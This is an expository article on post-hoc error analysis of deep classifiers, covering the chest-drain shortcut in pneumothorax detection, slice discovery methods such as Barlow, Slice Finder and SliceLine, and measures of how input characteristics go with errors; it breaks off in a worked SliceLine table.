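# Post-hoc error analysis of deep classifiers: what associations between inputs and errors reveal, and what they leave open

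## What error analysis of a trained classifier asks

Post-hoc error analysis is the study of the mistakes that a trained classifier makes. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an X-ray, a photograph or a sentence, and returns a label, such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". A deep classifier does this with a neural network of many layers. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples. Because nobody writes the resulting rule down, analysts can't read it to find out in advance which inputs the classifier will get wrong. Instead, they run the trained classifier on examples with known answers and look for properties of the inputs that are more common among the mistakes than among the successes.

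### The missing chest drain

In a well-known case from chest radiology, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a public neural network that labels X-rays for 14 chest conditions, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The network reproduces CheXNet, and its dataset holds 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that the pneumothoraces it had missed were very often ones without a drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and scored the two groups separately.

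The network reached an AUC of 0.87 over all pneumothorax cases. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain in the picture and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure looked good because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain.

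The team also compared positive predictive value, the share of "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung) predictions that are correct. It was 0.90 with a chest drain and 0.60 without one. This gap probably overstates the difference in performance, because positive predictive value rises when a disease is more common in a group, and pneumothorax is presumably far more common among people with chest drains. The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, so it is better evidence here.

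The difference matters because a patient with a drain is already being treated. Untreated pneumothoraces can be fatal, and the network did worst on them.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) call the general problem hidden stratification, in which a class contains unlabelled subsets and performance on some of them is much worse than the average suggests. A hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. A network that sorted limb X-rays into normal and abnormal had an AUC of 0.98 for abnormal images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease. The team links such gaps to subsets that are rare, visually subtle or badly labelled, and to misleading cues like the drain.

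### Where, what and why

The drain case raises three separate questions: where the network fails, what is associated with the failures, and why the network fails on those images. Anyone with the correct labels can answer the first by listing the test images the network gets wrong. The answer to the second is the absence of a drain. The popular answer to the third is that the network had learned to look for the drain instead of the collapsed lung. That is a claim about mechanism, meaning the computation by which a model turns an input into its prediction.

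An analyst can find by counting which properties of the inputs are associated with a classifier's errors, but needs further assumptions to explain why the model fails. If the errors are concentrated in images without drains, for example, the main assumption is that nothing else about those images accounts for the errors.

People often take this step without saying so. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, summarise the finding as showing that such models "make predictions based on the presence of chest drains". That may well be right, but the AUC figures also fit more ordinary explanations. Only a fifth of the test pneumothoraces lacked a drain, so the network had probably trained on fewer cases without drains than with them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the gap partly for that reason, and partly because they thought the labels were more reliable for images with drains.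 Lungs without a drain might also have collapsed less, and a small collapse is harder to see.

A later test in Munich came closer to identifying the mechanism. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) ran another public implementation of CheXNet on X-rays of 1,476 patients with a pneumothorax on one side and 4,782 without one. The size of each pneumothorax and the presence of a tube were recorded. When the network had to distinguish patients with an untreated pneumothorax from patients with a tube but no pneumothorax, the AUC fell to between 0.483 and 0.593, depending on the pneumothorax's size. When it had to distinguish treated pneumothoraces from patients with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube, the AUC was 0.801 to 0.875.

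A network that responded only to tubes would score near 0 in the first comparison, since all the tubes are in images without a pneumothorax. If the effects of the tube and the disease roughly cancel, the score should be near 0.5. The size of the collapse does not explain the low score either. For collapses wider than 2 cm the AUC was still only 0.550, and in this hospital small and large collapses had tubes about equally often. These results are much better evidence that the network relies on the tube than the original gap was, though they still assume that patients who have a tube but no pneumothorax are otherwise ordinary.

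The same pattern appears in newer models. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six that learned by matching X-rays to text. Five did better on images with drains. The sixth was no better than guessing at pneumothorax on another dataset, so it had little performance to lose. The team describes the pattern as "potential reliance" on the drain, and the comparison supports little more than that. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) gives a more direct hint for one of the six, MedCLIP. It reports that small classifiers attached to the model's later layers gave pneumothorax-free X-rays a higher pneumothorax score when a drain was present, a difference that pneumothorax itself can't explain.

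### What the analysis works with

Post-hoc error analysis begins after training has ended and does not change the model. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* lists only a trained classifier and a labelled validation dataset as starting materials. The labelled data should be held out from training, because a network can memorise its training examples, and its few mistakes on those are a poor guide to its mistakes on new inputs.

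Each held-out example then gets an error indicator. If the true label of example *i* is *yᵢ* and the classifier returns *ŷᵢ*, then

*eᵢ* = 1 if *ŷᵢ* ≠ *yᵢ*, and *eᵢ* = 0 otherwise.

The average of these zeros and ones over all the data under analysis is the base error rate. For a yes-or-no task, it usually helps to split the errors into false negatives and false positives. A false negative is a miss, such as a collapsed lung that the network classifies as healthy, and a false positive is a false alarm. The two can be associated with different properties. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of breast X-rays, links false negatives to architectural distortion (a disturbance in the pattern of the tissue) and false positives to breast density. Pooling the two kinds of error could make both associations harder to detect.

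A *characteristic* is a property of an input that can be present or absent or take a value, such as "outdoors" or "long question". A *slice* is a subset of the data whose members share one or more characteristics; other names for it are subgroup, subpopulation and stratum. An *error slice* is a slice on which the error rate is clearly higher than on comparable data. Eyuboglu and colleagues make "clearly" precise with a margin ε that depends on the application. In terms of error rates, their condition reads

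P(*e* = 1 | inside the slice) > P(*e* = 1 | outside the slice) + ε,

and for the models they trained themselves they set ε at ten percentage points.

A slice needs a high error rate and high *coherence*, the degree to which its members share one describable property. Error rate is not enough because grouping all the mistakes together gives a rate of 100%, whatever the images have in common. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A search that returns only the other 10% would suggest that the classifier fails on every such image. The slice has to contain all the images of zebras with people, including those the classifier gets right.

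Often nobody has recorded the characteristic that matters. CheXpert, a widely used collection of chest X-rays, has no drain labels, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a second classifier to supply them. In such cases analysts turn to *embeddings*. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a neural network computes for an input, and similar inputs tend to get nearby vectors. Many methods use the values in the next-to-last layer of the classifier under study as the embedding, while others take it from a separate network.

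The drain is also an example of a *spurious correlation*, a link between a characteristic and a class that holds in the data although the characteristic does not make an input a member of the class. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes an even plainer example in a collection of eye photographs. The images of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, came from a source that stored them 1,024 pixels wide, while the others were 512 pixels wide. The paper reports that a rule using only the width was right about the disease for 11,221 of 11,223 images. A classifier could therefore be highly accurate on such data without having learned anything about eyes, but the correlation does not prove that a given classifier used the width.

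### From reading errors by hand to automated search

Error analysis began with people looking at mistakes, as the radiologist did with the X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this error auditing. It doesn't require a list of suspected problems in advance, but it depends on what the auditor notices, and a rare subset is easy to miss.

In a second tradition, researchers choose the groups beforehand and compare error rates across them. The landmark example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them for gender and skin type, and submitted them to products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. The error rate was between 20.8% and 34.7%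 for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits but 61.0% to 72.4% of the errors.

The two researchers had no access to the programs' training data or inner workings, and did not need it for this purpose. Because the African portraits tended to have lower resolution, they repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, where image quality was more even, and found much the same pattern. They still warned that darker skin by itself might not be the cause, since it could be associated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

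Comparing recorded groups is still the standard approach in medical imaging, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). It can only find differences between groups that somebody recorded. From about 2019, researchers therefore began to automate the search for groups, or slices, first in tables, where a slice is a simple condition on a column, and then in images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version that grouped their pneumothorax images by similarity of embedding. Drains appeared in 17% of images in a high-error group and 84% in a low-error group. The same procedure found nothing useful in the limb X-rays.

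Algorithms of this kind are now called slice discovery methods, and they find gaps that recorded groups miss. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied one to a classifier for enlarged hearts. It repeatedly found groups of X-rays with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. None of the 20 recorded attributes, which included age, sex and other illnesses, defined a group with accuracy that low. The discovered groups did not match those attributes well, so the team knew that the classifier did badly on them but could not readily say what the X-rays in each group had in common.

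### Describing failures and predicting them

Related work tries to predict whether a classifier will fail on a particular input. Such a predictor gives each new input a score, for instance the model's own confidence or the distance between the input's embedding and those of familiar examples. A hospital might use these scores to send doubtful scans to a doctor, but the scores need not show what the doubtful scans have in common. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* reports uncertainty scores for individual scans, using a program that outlines the liver. It separately reports that the program's most common failure was to draw the left lobe too small in enlarged livers, which gives a developer an idea of which scans to collect.

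A description can be true and important and still predict individual errors poorly. Buolamwini and Gebru found that IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, the highest error rate they reported. Even so, predicting an error for every portrait in that group would be wrong about two times in three.

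## Measuring how strongly a characteristic goes with errors

An analyst can measure the link between a characteristic and a classifier's errors in several ways, and the same data can show a link that looks strong on one measure and modest on another. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla et al., 2021) provides a good example for comparing these measures. It introduces Barlow, a system that looks for visual characteristics that go with an image classifier's errors, without anyone having to label the images for those characteristics beforehand. Singla and colleagues tested Barlow on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "purse" and "Rhodesian Ridgeback".

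### From features to rules

Barlow takes its characteristics from a second network, separate from the classifier under study. This network is trained adversarially, which means it learns to label images correctly even as they are repeatedly altered in the small ways most likely to cause errors. Networks trained this way tend to respond more to patterns people can see, such as shapes and textures, and less to faint pixel patterns. Barlow uses the values in the network's last layer. Each value is a *feature*, a number that is high when the image contains a certain visual pattern and low when it doesn't.

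Barlow then analyzes one class at a time. It marks each image in the class as correctly or incorrectly classified and calculates the mutual information (explained below) between each feature and that mark. It keeps the 20 features with the highest mutual information and fits a decision tree to them. The fitting algorithm finds the feature and cut-off value that best separate the errors from the correct predictions, splits the images there, and repeats the search within each part. Barlow's trees make at most three splits in a row, so each image ends up in one of at most eight final groups, called leaves, and each leaf is described by a rule with at most three conditions.

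For purses, one such rule has a single condition, that a feature responding to buckles is low. The classifier gets 30.85% of all purse images wrong, which is the base error rate. It gets 41.79% wrong among images where the buckle feature is low, and these images account for 64.09% of all the errors. This last figure is the *error coverage*, the share of all errors that fall inside a slice.

Applied to about 1,300 images, these rates give roughly the following counts:

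| | Wrong | Right | All | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle feature low | 257 | 358 | 615 | 41.8% |
| Buckle feature high | 144 | 541 | 685 | 21.0% |
| All purses | 401 | 899 | 1,300 | 30.8% |

A typical ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images and only 50 validation images, so these are probably errors on training images. That gives the analysis enough errors to count, but the rates on new photographs could well differ.

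### Seven numbers from one table

The *error-rate difference* is the error rate inside the slice minus the error rate outside it. Here that is 41.8 − 21.0, or about 21 percentage points. Singla and colleagues report a rise of about 11 points over the base error rate. This rise is smaller because the base rate already includes the low-buckle images, which are nearly half of the class.

The *risk ratio* divides the two rates instead of subtracting them. Here it is 41.8 / 21.0, or about 2, so the classifier is about twice as likely to get a purse wrong when the buckle feature is low. The ratio doesn't show how large the rates are, since an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% also gives 2. It's best to report it together with the difference.

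A relative of the risk ratio compares the slice with all the data. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, call it the error ratio:

error ratio = P(*e* = 1 | characteristic) / P(*e* = 1) = P(characteristic | *e* = 1) / P(characteristic).

The second form divides the characteristic's share of the errors by its share of all images, and it gives the same number as the first. For the purses, the first form is 0.418 / 0.308, or about 1.35, and the second is 64% / 47%, also about 1.35.

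Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had people compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with typical images of its class and mark which of 16 factors, such as pose or lighting, set it apart. For 2,200 models, they then calculated each factor's error ratio, which is the model's error rate on images with that factor divided by its overall error rate. One Vision Transformer was right on 84% of all images, but its error ratios for unusual texture, partly hidden objects and unusual subcategories (such as a different breed) were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it got about 32% to 34% of those images wrong.

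However, the more common a characteristic is, the lower its maximum error ratio. A characteristic present in 80% of the images can't have a ratio above 1.25, because it can't be present in more than 100% of the errors. The annotators ticked pose and background for about 80% of the images. The team therefore kept only the main factor for each image, choosing it by matching the ticked factors to the annotator's written description.

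The *odds ratio* replaces rates with odds, the number of errors for each correct answer. The odds are 257 / 358 = 0.72 inside the slice and 144 / 541 = 0.27 outside, and their ratio is about 2.7. People often read an odds ratio as if it were a risk ratio. That does little harm when errors are rare, but the two come apart as errors become common. If *p*₀ is the error rate in the comparison group,

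risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ × odds ratio).

When errors are common, an odds ratio can be much larger than the corresponding risk ratio. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* tested a system that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). The system put at least one false mark on 88% of the mammograms, and the odds ratio for a false mark in extremely dense breasts was 7.4 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 28.6). If 85% of the comparison mammograms had a false mark, that odds ratio would correspond to 98% of the mammograms of extremely dense breasts, a risk ratio of only 1.15.

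Converting an odds ratio to a risk ratio can introduce errors. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, the breast X-ray study that linked misses to architectural distortion, reports an odds ratio of 2.58 for that characteristic and a risk ratio of 1.04. But its classifier missed 19.0% of abnormal image patches with architectural distortion and 7.3% of all abnormal patches, so the true risk ratio must be well above 2. The 1.04 probably arose because the conversion, as the paper describes it, used the prevalence of the characteristic where the formula requires the error rate of the comparison group. The paper's odds ratios are more reliable than its risk ratios.

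*Chi-square* measures how far the table is from what one would expect if the characteristic and the errors had nothing to do with each other. In that case, the 615 low-buckle images would have the base error rate and contain about 190 errors. They contain 257, which is 67 more. Chi-square squares this gap, divides it by the expected count in each of the four inner cells of the table, and adds up the results:

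χ² = 67.3² × (1/189.7 + 1/425.3 + 1/211.3 + 1/473.7) ≈ 65.

For a table of this size, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance only 5% of the time. The value here is far higher, at 65, but it is weaker evidence than this comparison suggests because Barlow chose the buckle feature and its cut-off for separating the errors in these same images. Chi-square also grows with the amount of data. With ten times as many images and the same error rates, it would be about 650, even though the association would be no stronger. It therefore indicates how confident one can be that some association exists, but is a poor measure of the association's strength.

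*Mutual information* measures how much knowing the characteristic reduces the uncertainty about whether the classifier is wrong. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If a share *p* of the images are errors, the uncertainty is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The uncertainty is 0.89 bits for all purses, 0.98 bits for those where the buckle feature is low, and 0.74 bits for those where it is high. The average of the two groups, weighted by their number of images, is about 0.85 bits. Knowing whether the feature is low or high therefore removes about 0.037 of the 0.89 bits, or 4% of the uncertainty. Barlow uses mutual information to choose features partly because it can detect nonlinear relationships, such as errors being common at both very low and very high values of a feature.

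### Why a doubled error rate leaves most errors unexplained

The same table gives a risk ratio of 2 and a reduction in uncertainty of only 4%. The reduction is small because both groups contain a mix of correct and incorrect classifications. The classifier is right on 58% of the low-buckle images, and 144 errors, more than a third of the total, are in the other group. It is harder to guess whether the classifier is wrong on a low-buckle image than on an average purse, because the low-buckle error rate of 42% is closer to 50% than the overall rate of 31%.

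Suppose someone has to guess, for each purse, whether the classifier got it right. Guessing "right" every time succeeds for 899 of the 1,300 images, or 69%. Guessing "wrong" whenever the buckle feature is low, and "right" otherwise, succeeds for 257 + 541 = 798 images, or 61%. The feature is associated with errors in these figures, but using it this way makes the guesses worse, because switching a guess from "right" to "wrong" helps only where the error rate is above 50%.

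If the low-buckle images had the same 21.0% error rate as the others, the 615 images would contain about 129 errors instead of 257. The total would fall by 128, from 401 to 273, so about two thirds of the errors would remain. Even this reduction is optimistic, since it assumes that whatever makes the low-buckle images harder can be removed completely. The coverage of 64% overstates the share of errors that buckles account for, because a slice with 47% of the images would contain about 47% of the errors even if buckles made no difference.

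A developer could still use the finding to decide which training photographs to collect first, namely purses with no visible buckle.

### Error rate against coverage

An analyst can nearly always find a slice with a higher error rate by making it smaller. At one extreme is a slice with a single misclassified purse, which has an error rate of 100% and covers 0.25% of the errors. At the other is the whole class, which covers all the errors at the base rate. Useful slices lie somewhere in between, and the three quantities are tied together:

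error coverage = share of the images in the slice × error rate in the slice / base error rate.

Barlow weighs a leaf's error rate against its error coverage by multiplying the two, and calls the product the leaf's *importance value*. The low-buckle group has an importance value of 0.418 × 0.641 = 0.268, and the high-buckle group has 0.210 × 0.359 = 0.075. The sum over all the leaves is the *average leaf error rate*, which is 0.343 for this split. It is the error rate of the leaf each error falls in, averaged over all the errors. It ranges from the base rate of 0.308, for a tree that separates nothing, to 1, for a tree that separates errors from correct predictions perfectly. The buckle split covers 5% of that range.

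Suppose a second condition picks out 100 of the 615 low-buckle images, and 60 of those are errors (these numbers are invented). This smaller slice has an error rate of 60%, well above 42%, but it covers only 15% of the errors and its importance value is 0.09. The average leaf error rate of the whole tree rises slightly, from 0.343 to 0.353. Extra splits can't lower that average, so the score favors ever smaller leaves, which are harder to describe and to trust. This is one reason to limit the depth of the tree.

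The importance value is useful only for comparing leaves within one tree. For example, the undivided class of all purses has an importance value of 0.308, higher than that of the low-buckle group, even though it doesn't isolate any characteristic that goes with errors.

The same problem arises for newer tools. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, which does for text classifiers roughly what Barlow does for image classifiers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's internal values from a few active units at a time, in the hope that each unit will stand for one recognisable concept. In the paper's example, the classifier sorts news articles into four topics, and the autoencoder has 6,144 units, of which only 8 can be active for any one token (a word or piece of a word).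 SAEfarer ranks the units by the classifier's error rate on the articles that activate them. A unit active in only two articles, both misclassified, would rank first. The tool therefore shows, next to the error rate, the share of all articles in which the unit is active, and it lets the user filter the list.

Unlike Barlow, SAEfarer takes its features from the classifier under study, so a SAEfarer unit reflects something in the classifier's activations, though it may play no part in the wrong answer. An association that Barlow finds between buckles and errors doesn't show that the classifier represents buckles at all.

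### Grouping by true label or by prediction

An analyst has to decide which images to compare before calculating any of these measures. Singla and colleagues group the images of a class in two ways. For example, the class could be the Rhodesian Ridgeback, a breed of dog, and the characteristic could be a missing dog collar.

Grouping by true label puts all the photographs of Ridgebacks together. An error in this group is a Ridgeback that the classifier labeled as something else, which is a false negative for that class. If errors are more common without a collar, the classifier misses Ridgebacks more often when they aren't wearing one. Grouping by prediction puts together all the photographs that the classifier labeled as Ridgebacks. An error in this group is a false positive, which may be another dog or something that isn't a dog. If these errors are more common without a collar, a prediction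 of "Ridgeback" is less reliable when the picture has no collar in it.

An association can appear when images are grouped by predicted class and be absent when they are grouped by true class, or the reverse. Suppose the classifier recognises 90 of 100 Ridgebacks with collars and 90 of 100 without, so collars make no difference among true Ridgebacks. It also labels 10 dogs of other breeds with collars and 60 without collars as Ridgebacks. Then 10% of its 100 "Ridgeback" answers for dogs with collars are wrong, compared with 40% of its 150 for dogs without.

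People choosing photographs to add to the training data usually care about the true label. But a user of the finished classifier has only its prediction, so a warning such as "be careful with this answer when there is no collar" has to come from grouping images by prediction. The classifier's output then determines which images are compared, which can distort the comparison.

### Several characteristics at once

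Characteristics tend to come in bundles. Purses without a visible buckle might also be smaller in the picture, or photographed from behind. *Logistic regression* is the standard way to look at several characteristics together. It models the logarithm of the odds of an error as a sum:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that the classifier is wrong, and each *x* is 1 if a characteristic is present and 0 if it isn't. With only the buckle feature in the model, β₀ = −1.32 is the log odds of an error when the feature is high, and β₁ = 0.99 is how much the log odds increase when it is low. Raising *e* to the power of 0.99 gives 2.7, the odds ratio from the table.

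When the model includes more characteristics, β₁ becomes the difference in log odds between images that have the characteristic and images that don't, with the other characteristics held the same. If low-buckle purses were harder only because they were smaller, β₁ would drop towards zero once size was in the model. The regression can only adjust for characteristics that somebody has recorded, and it needs enough images that have one characteristic without the other. If every low-buckle purse were also small, no regression could separate buckle position from size.

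*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) fitted such a regression to the errors of programs that classify gender from a face, with 17 yes-or-no inputs for the attributes of the face. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age were all clearly associated with errors, while the effect of skin colour was negligible. This is compatible with Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, because the two studies used different programs and pictures and measured different things. Buolamwini and Gebru compared raw error rates between groups, whereas a coefficient for skin colour compares faces that are alike in the other attributes in the model. A product could therefore have a near-zero coefficient for skin colour and still misclassify darker-skinned women far more often than other people.

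The researchers also used a version of logistic regression that keeps coefficients stable by pulling them all towards zero. When two characteristics usually occur together, this method tends to split their association with errors between them, so a characteristic with a small coefficient may still be associated with errors.

The breast X-ray study fitted one regression to the misses and another to the false alarms. Among 7,248 normal patches, the odds of a false alarm were 3.86 times as high for the densest breasts as for the least dense (interval 2.49 to 5.99), after adjusting for age and race. The differences between age groups were significant in the simple comparisons but not in the regression, where the odds ratio for patients over 70 was 0.92 (interval 0.70 to 1.20). Breast density decreases with age, so it could explain the age differences, and *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance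 gaps in deep learning-based classification* gives this explanation.

The simple comparisons are a poor baseline, though. The team redrew its test set at random 200 times, calculated the error rate each time, and ran a significance test on the resulting values. With this procedure, more redraws make almost any difference significant, even with no new patients. The team also found no significant difference for architectural distortion (*p* = 0.575), even though the classifier missed those patches far more often than others. Some of the associations that disappeared in the regression may never have been well supported.

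A plain regression assumes that each characteristic multiplies the odds of an error by the same amount, regardless of the other characteristics. If that is wrong, the analyst can add an *interaction*, an extra term β₃*x*₁*x*₂ that counts only when both characteristics are present. Whether there is an interaction depends on the scale. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of ordinary photographs, 20% of dark ones, 20% of blurred ones and 54% of those that are both. Darkness adds 15 points to the error rate of sharp photographs and 34 points to that of blurred ones, so there is a strong interaction on the scale of error rates. But darkness multiplies the odds of an error by 4.75 in both cases, so β₃ is zero. The error rates are also needed to estimate how many people a product will fail. Decision trees like Barlow's can represent interactions without an extra term, because each split applies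 only within its own branch, but they show an interaction only if the relevant splits are among the few they make.

### Training a second classifier to predict errors

Regression on the error indicator is a simple classifier that predicts another classifier's errors. Some researchers make that prediction the main goal. *PredictaBoard* (2025) calls a model an *assessor* if it takes a description of an input and returns the probability that another system will handle it correctly, without using that system's output. One assessor in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. Its inputs are ratings of 18 demands that a question makes on a language model, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess.

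Misra, Liu and Mahmud (2021), in *Accountable Error Characterization*, tried the idea on a classifier trained on film reviews to label text as positive, neutral or negative. It was right on only 60% of 11,664 tweets about airlines. They took equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions and trained a random forest on 80% of them to predict which were errors. The forest used features a person can read: question words, emotional words, mentions of times and organisations, and grammatical relations. Of the remaining 1,862 tweets, 33 of the 40 that the forest rated most likely to be errors were errors, compared with 30 of the 40 on which the original classifier was least confident. For the top 50, the counts were 38 for the forest and 37 for low confidence, and for the top 10, low confidence did slightly better. These differences are too small to show that the forest is the better predictor.

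The forest also ranks the features by how useful they were for its predictions, with thanks, questions and the word "no" near the top. Unlike a regression coefficient, the ranking doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the chance of an error. Simple models also aren't always worse at prediction. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) compared logistic regression with a small neural network at predicting language models' errors. The regression sometimes did slightly better for language models of up to about 3 billion parameters, while the neural network tended to do better for larger models and harder data.

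*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) predicts when CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, is wrong. It feeds the 300 most active of 49,152 sparse autoencoder units into a five-layer network. The AUC was 0.814 on ImageNet and 0.939 on CIFAR-10, a simpler collection with ten classes, where the strongest rival method had 0.917. The team had blurred or corrupted many of the test images, or altered them to fool CLIP, so part of the task was to recognise damaged pictures. A person may be able to name some of the 300 units, but the five-layer network that combines them is about as hard to interpret as CLIP itself.

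### Can people tell what the features are?

Every measure in this section relies on the characteristic being named correctly. This may not hold for Barlow, where a name such as "buckle" is a person's label for a column of numbers. To help people choose a name, Barlow shows the images with the highest values of a feature, heat maps of where in each image the feature responds, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate it. If people misread these pictures, the conclusion can be false even when the statistics are sound. Low values are especially hard to interpret, because they may mean that a purse has no buckle or that its buckle is blurred, hidden or unusual.

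Singla and colleagues tested this with crowd workers on 1,200 visualisations and concluded that the visualisations help people understand the features. They also ran a study with 14 practitioners and concluded that the results can help engineers with error analysis and debugging. Fourteen people are enough to find out whether a tool makes sense to its intended users, but not to estimate how often it would lead them to a better classifier.

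A pilot study of SAEfarer with five doctoral students, reported by Kerrigan and colleagues, shows where such reading can fail. The students found it useful to rank features by errors, but some came across features with high error rates where the classifier's confusion seemed reasonable. The tool showed only short snippets of each article, so they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong. Some features had no clear meaning, and others behaved differently when a student typed in a test sentence. In ImageNet, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that models do worst on the factors for which the original labels are least accurate, so some of the "errors" behind a high error ratio may be correct answers.

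Singla and colleagues state that their analysis is correlational, so even if the labels are correct and the features are well named, the missing buckle may or may not cause the errors.

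## Searching combinations of named characteristics

Some failures show up clearly only when two characteristics occur together. A classifier might be fairly reliable on snowy photographs and on night photographs but fail on most photographs of snow at night. An analyst who checks one characteristic at a time will see a weaker version of that failure, so it makes sense to check combinations too, but their number grows quickly. Thirty yes-or-no characteristics form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. If a condition can also require a characteristic to be absent, the pairs define 1,740 slices and the triples 32,480. Across all lengths, with each characteristic present, absent or ignored, there are 3³⁰ combinations, or about 206 trillion.

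Most of these slices are empty. Each of an image's 30 characteristics can be either a condition or ignored, so one image belongs to about a billion slices, and 10,000 images can fill at most about 5% of the total. Adding a condition to a slice never adds images to it. If each characteristic is present in half of 10,000 images, independently of the others, three conditions leave about 1,250 images and ten leave about 10. Most of the methods below rely on this because once a slice is too small to be useful, the search can skip every narrower slice inside it.

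### Slice Finder: short descriptions first

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced Slice Finder for data in tables, where every column is a ready-made characteristic. Their main example is a classifier that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Slice Finder uses log loss instead of the error rate. Log loss is high when the classifier gave the correct answer a low probability, so a confident mistake counts for more than a hesitant one. The program compares the average loss inside a slice with the average loss outside it and divides the difference by the typical spread of the individual losses:

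effect size = √2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside).

An effect size of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. In the census data, men have an average loss of 0.41 and women 0.22, which gives men an effect size of 0.28. People in professional occupations have a higher average loss, at 0.45, but an effect size of only 0.18, because everyone else averages about 0.33.

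The user chooses a minimum effect size and the number of slices to return, *k*. Slice Finder then searches a *lattice*, a hierarchy in which each slice sits below all the broader slices that contain it. For example, "married and over 40" sits below both "married" and "over 40". The search works down one level at a time:

1. The program divides numerical columns into ranges and lists every slice with a single condition, such as "education = Masters".
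2. It calculates the effect size of each slice. Slices that reach the minimum become candidates, and the program sets the rest aside.
3. It tests the candidates for statistical significance, largest first, using alpha-investing, a procedure that limits false discoveries over many tests. It reports the slices that pass and sets aside those that fail.
4. If it has reported fewer than *k* slices, it adds one more condition to each slice it set aside, skips any result that lies inside a reported slice, and goes back to step 2.

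A slice with two conditions therefore appears only if neither condition was enough alone. This keeps the descriptions short, but the same people can still appear in several slices. The first five slices for the census data were married people (14,065), husbands (12,463), wives (1,406), and two groups of 94 and 67 people with particular capital gains. Husbands and wives add up to 13,869, or 99% of the number of married people, so their two slices almost certainly repeat the married slice. Step 4 can't remove the repeats, because each of these three slices has only one condition.

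Because of the same step, once Slice Finder has reported "married", which covers nearly half the data, it never searches that slice for a smaller group with a much higher loss. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this rule could hide the most interesting slices. The search works as Chung and colleagues intended, preferring few conditions, then large size, then large effect, but Sagadeeva and Boehm want a different kind of slice.

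### SliceLine: a score for error and size

SliceLine gives every slice a score and searches for the highest:

score = α × (error rate in slice / base error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all images / images in slice − 1).

The first bracket is the error ratio from the previous section minus 1, and the second is a penalty for small slices. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The whole dataset always scores 0, and SliceLine reports only slices that score higher.

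Suppose that a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 photographs, with these (invented) counts:

| Slice | Images | Errors | Error rate | Score, α = 0.95 | Score, α = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | 200 | 50 | 25% | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| Night | 250 | 45 | 18% | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Blur | 100 | 12 | 12% | −0.26 | −1.64 |
| Snow and night | 50 | 30 | 60% | 3.80 | 0.20 |
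| Snow, night and blur | 10 | 8 | 80% | 1.70 | −14.20 |

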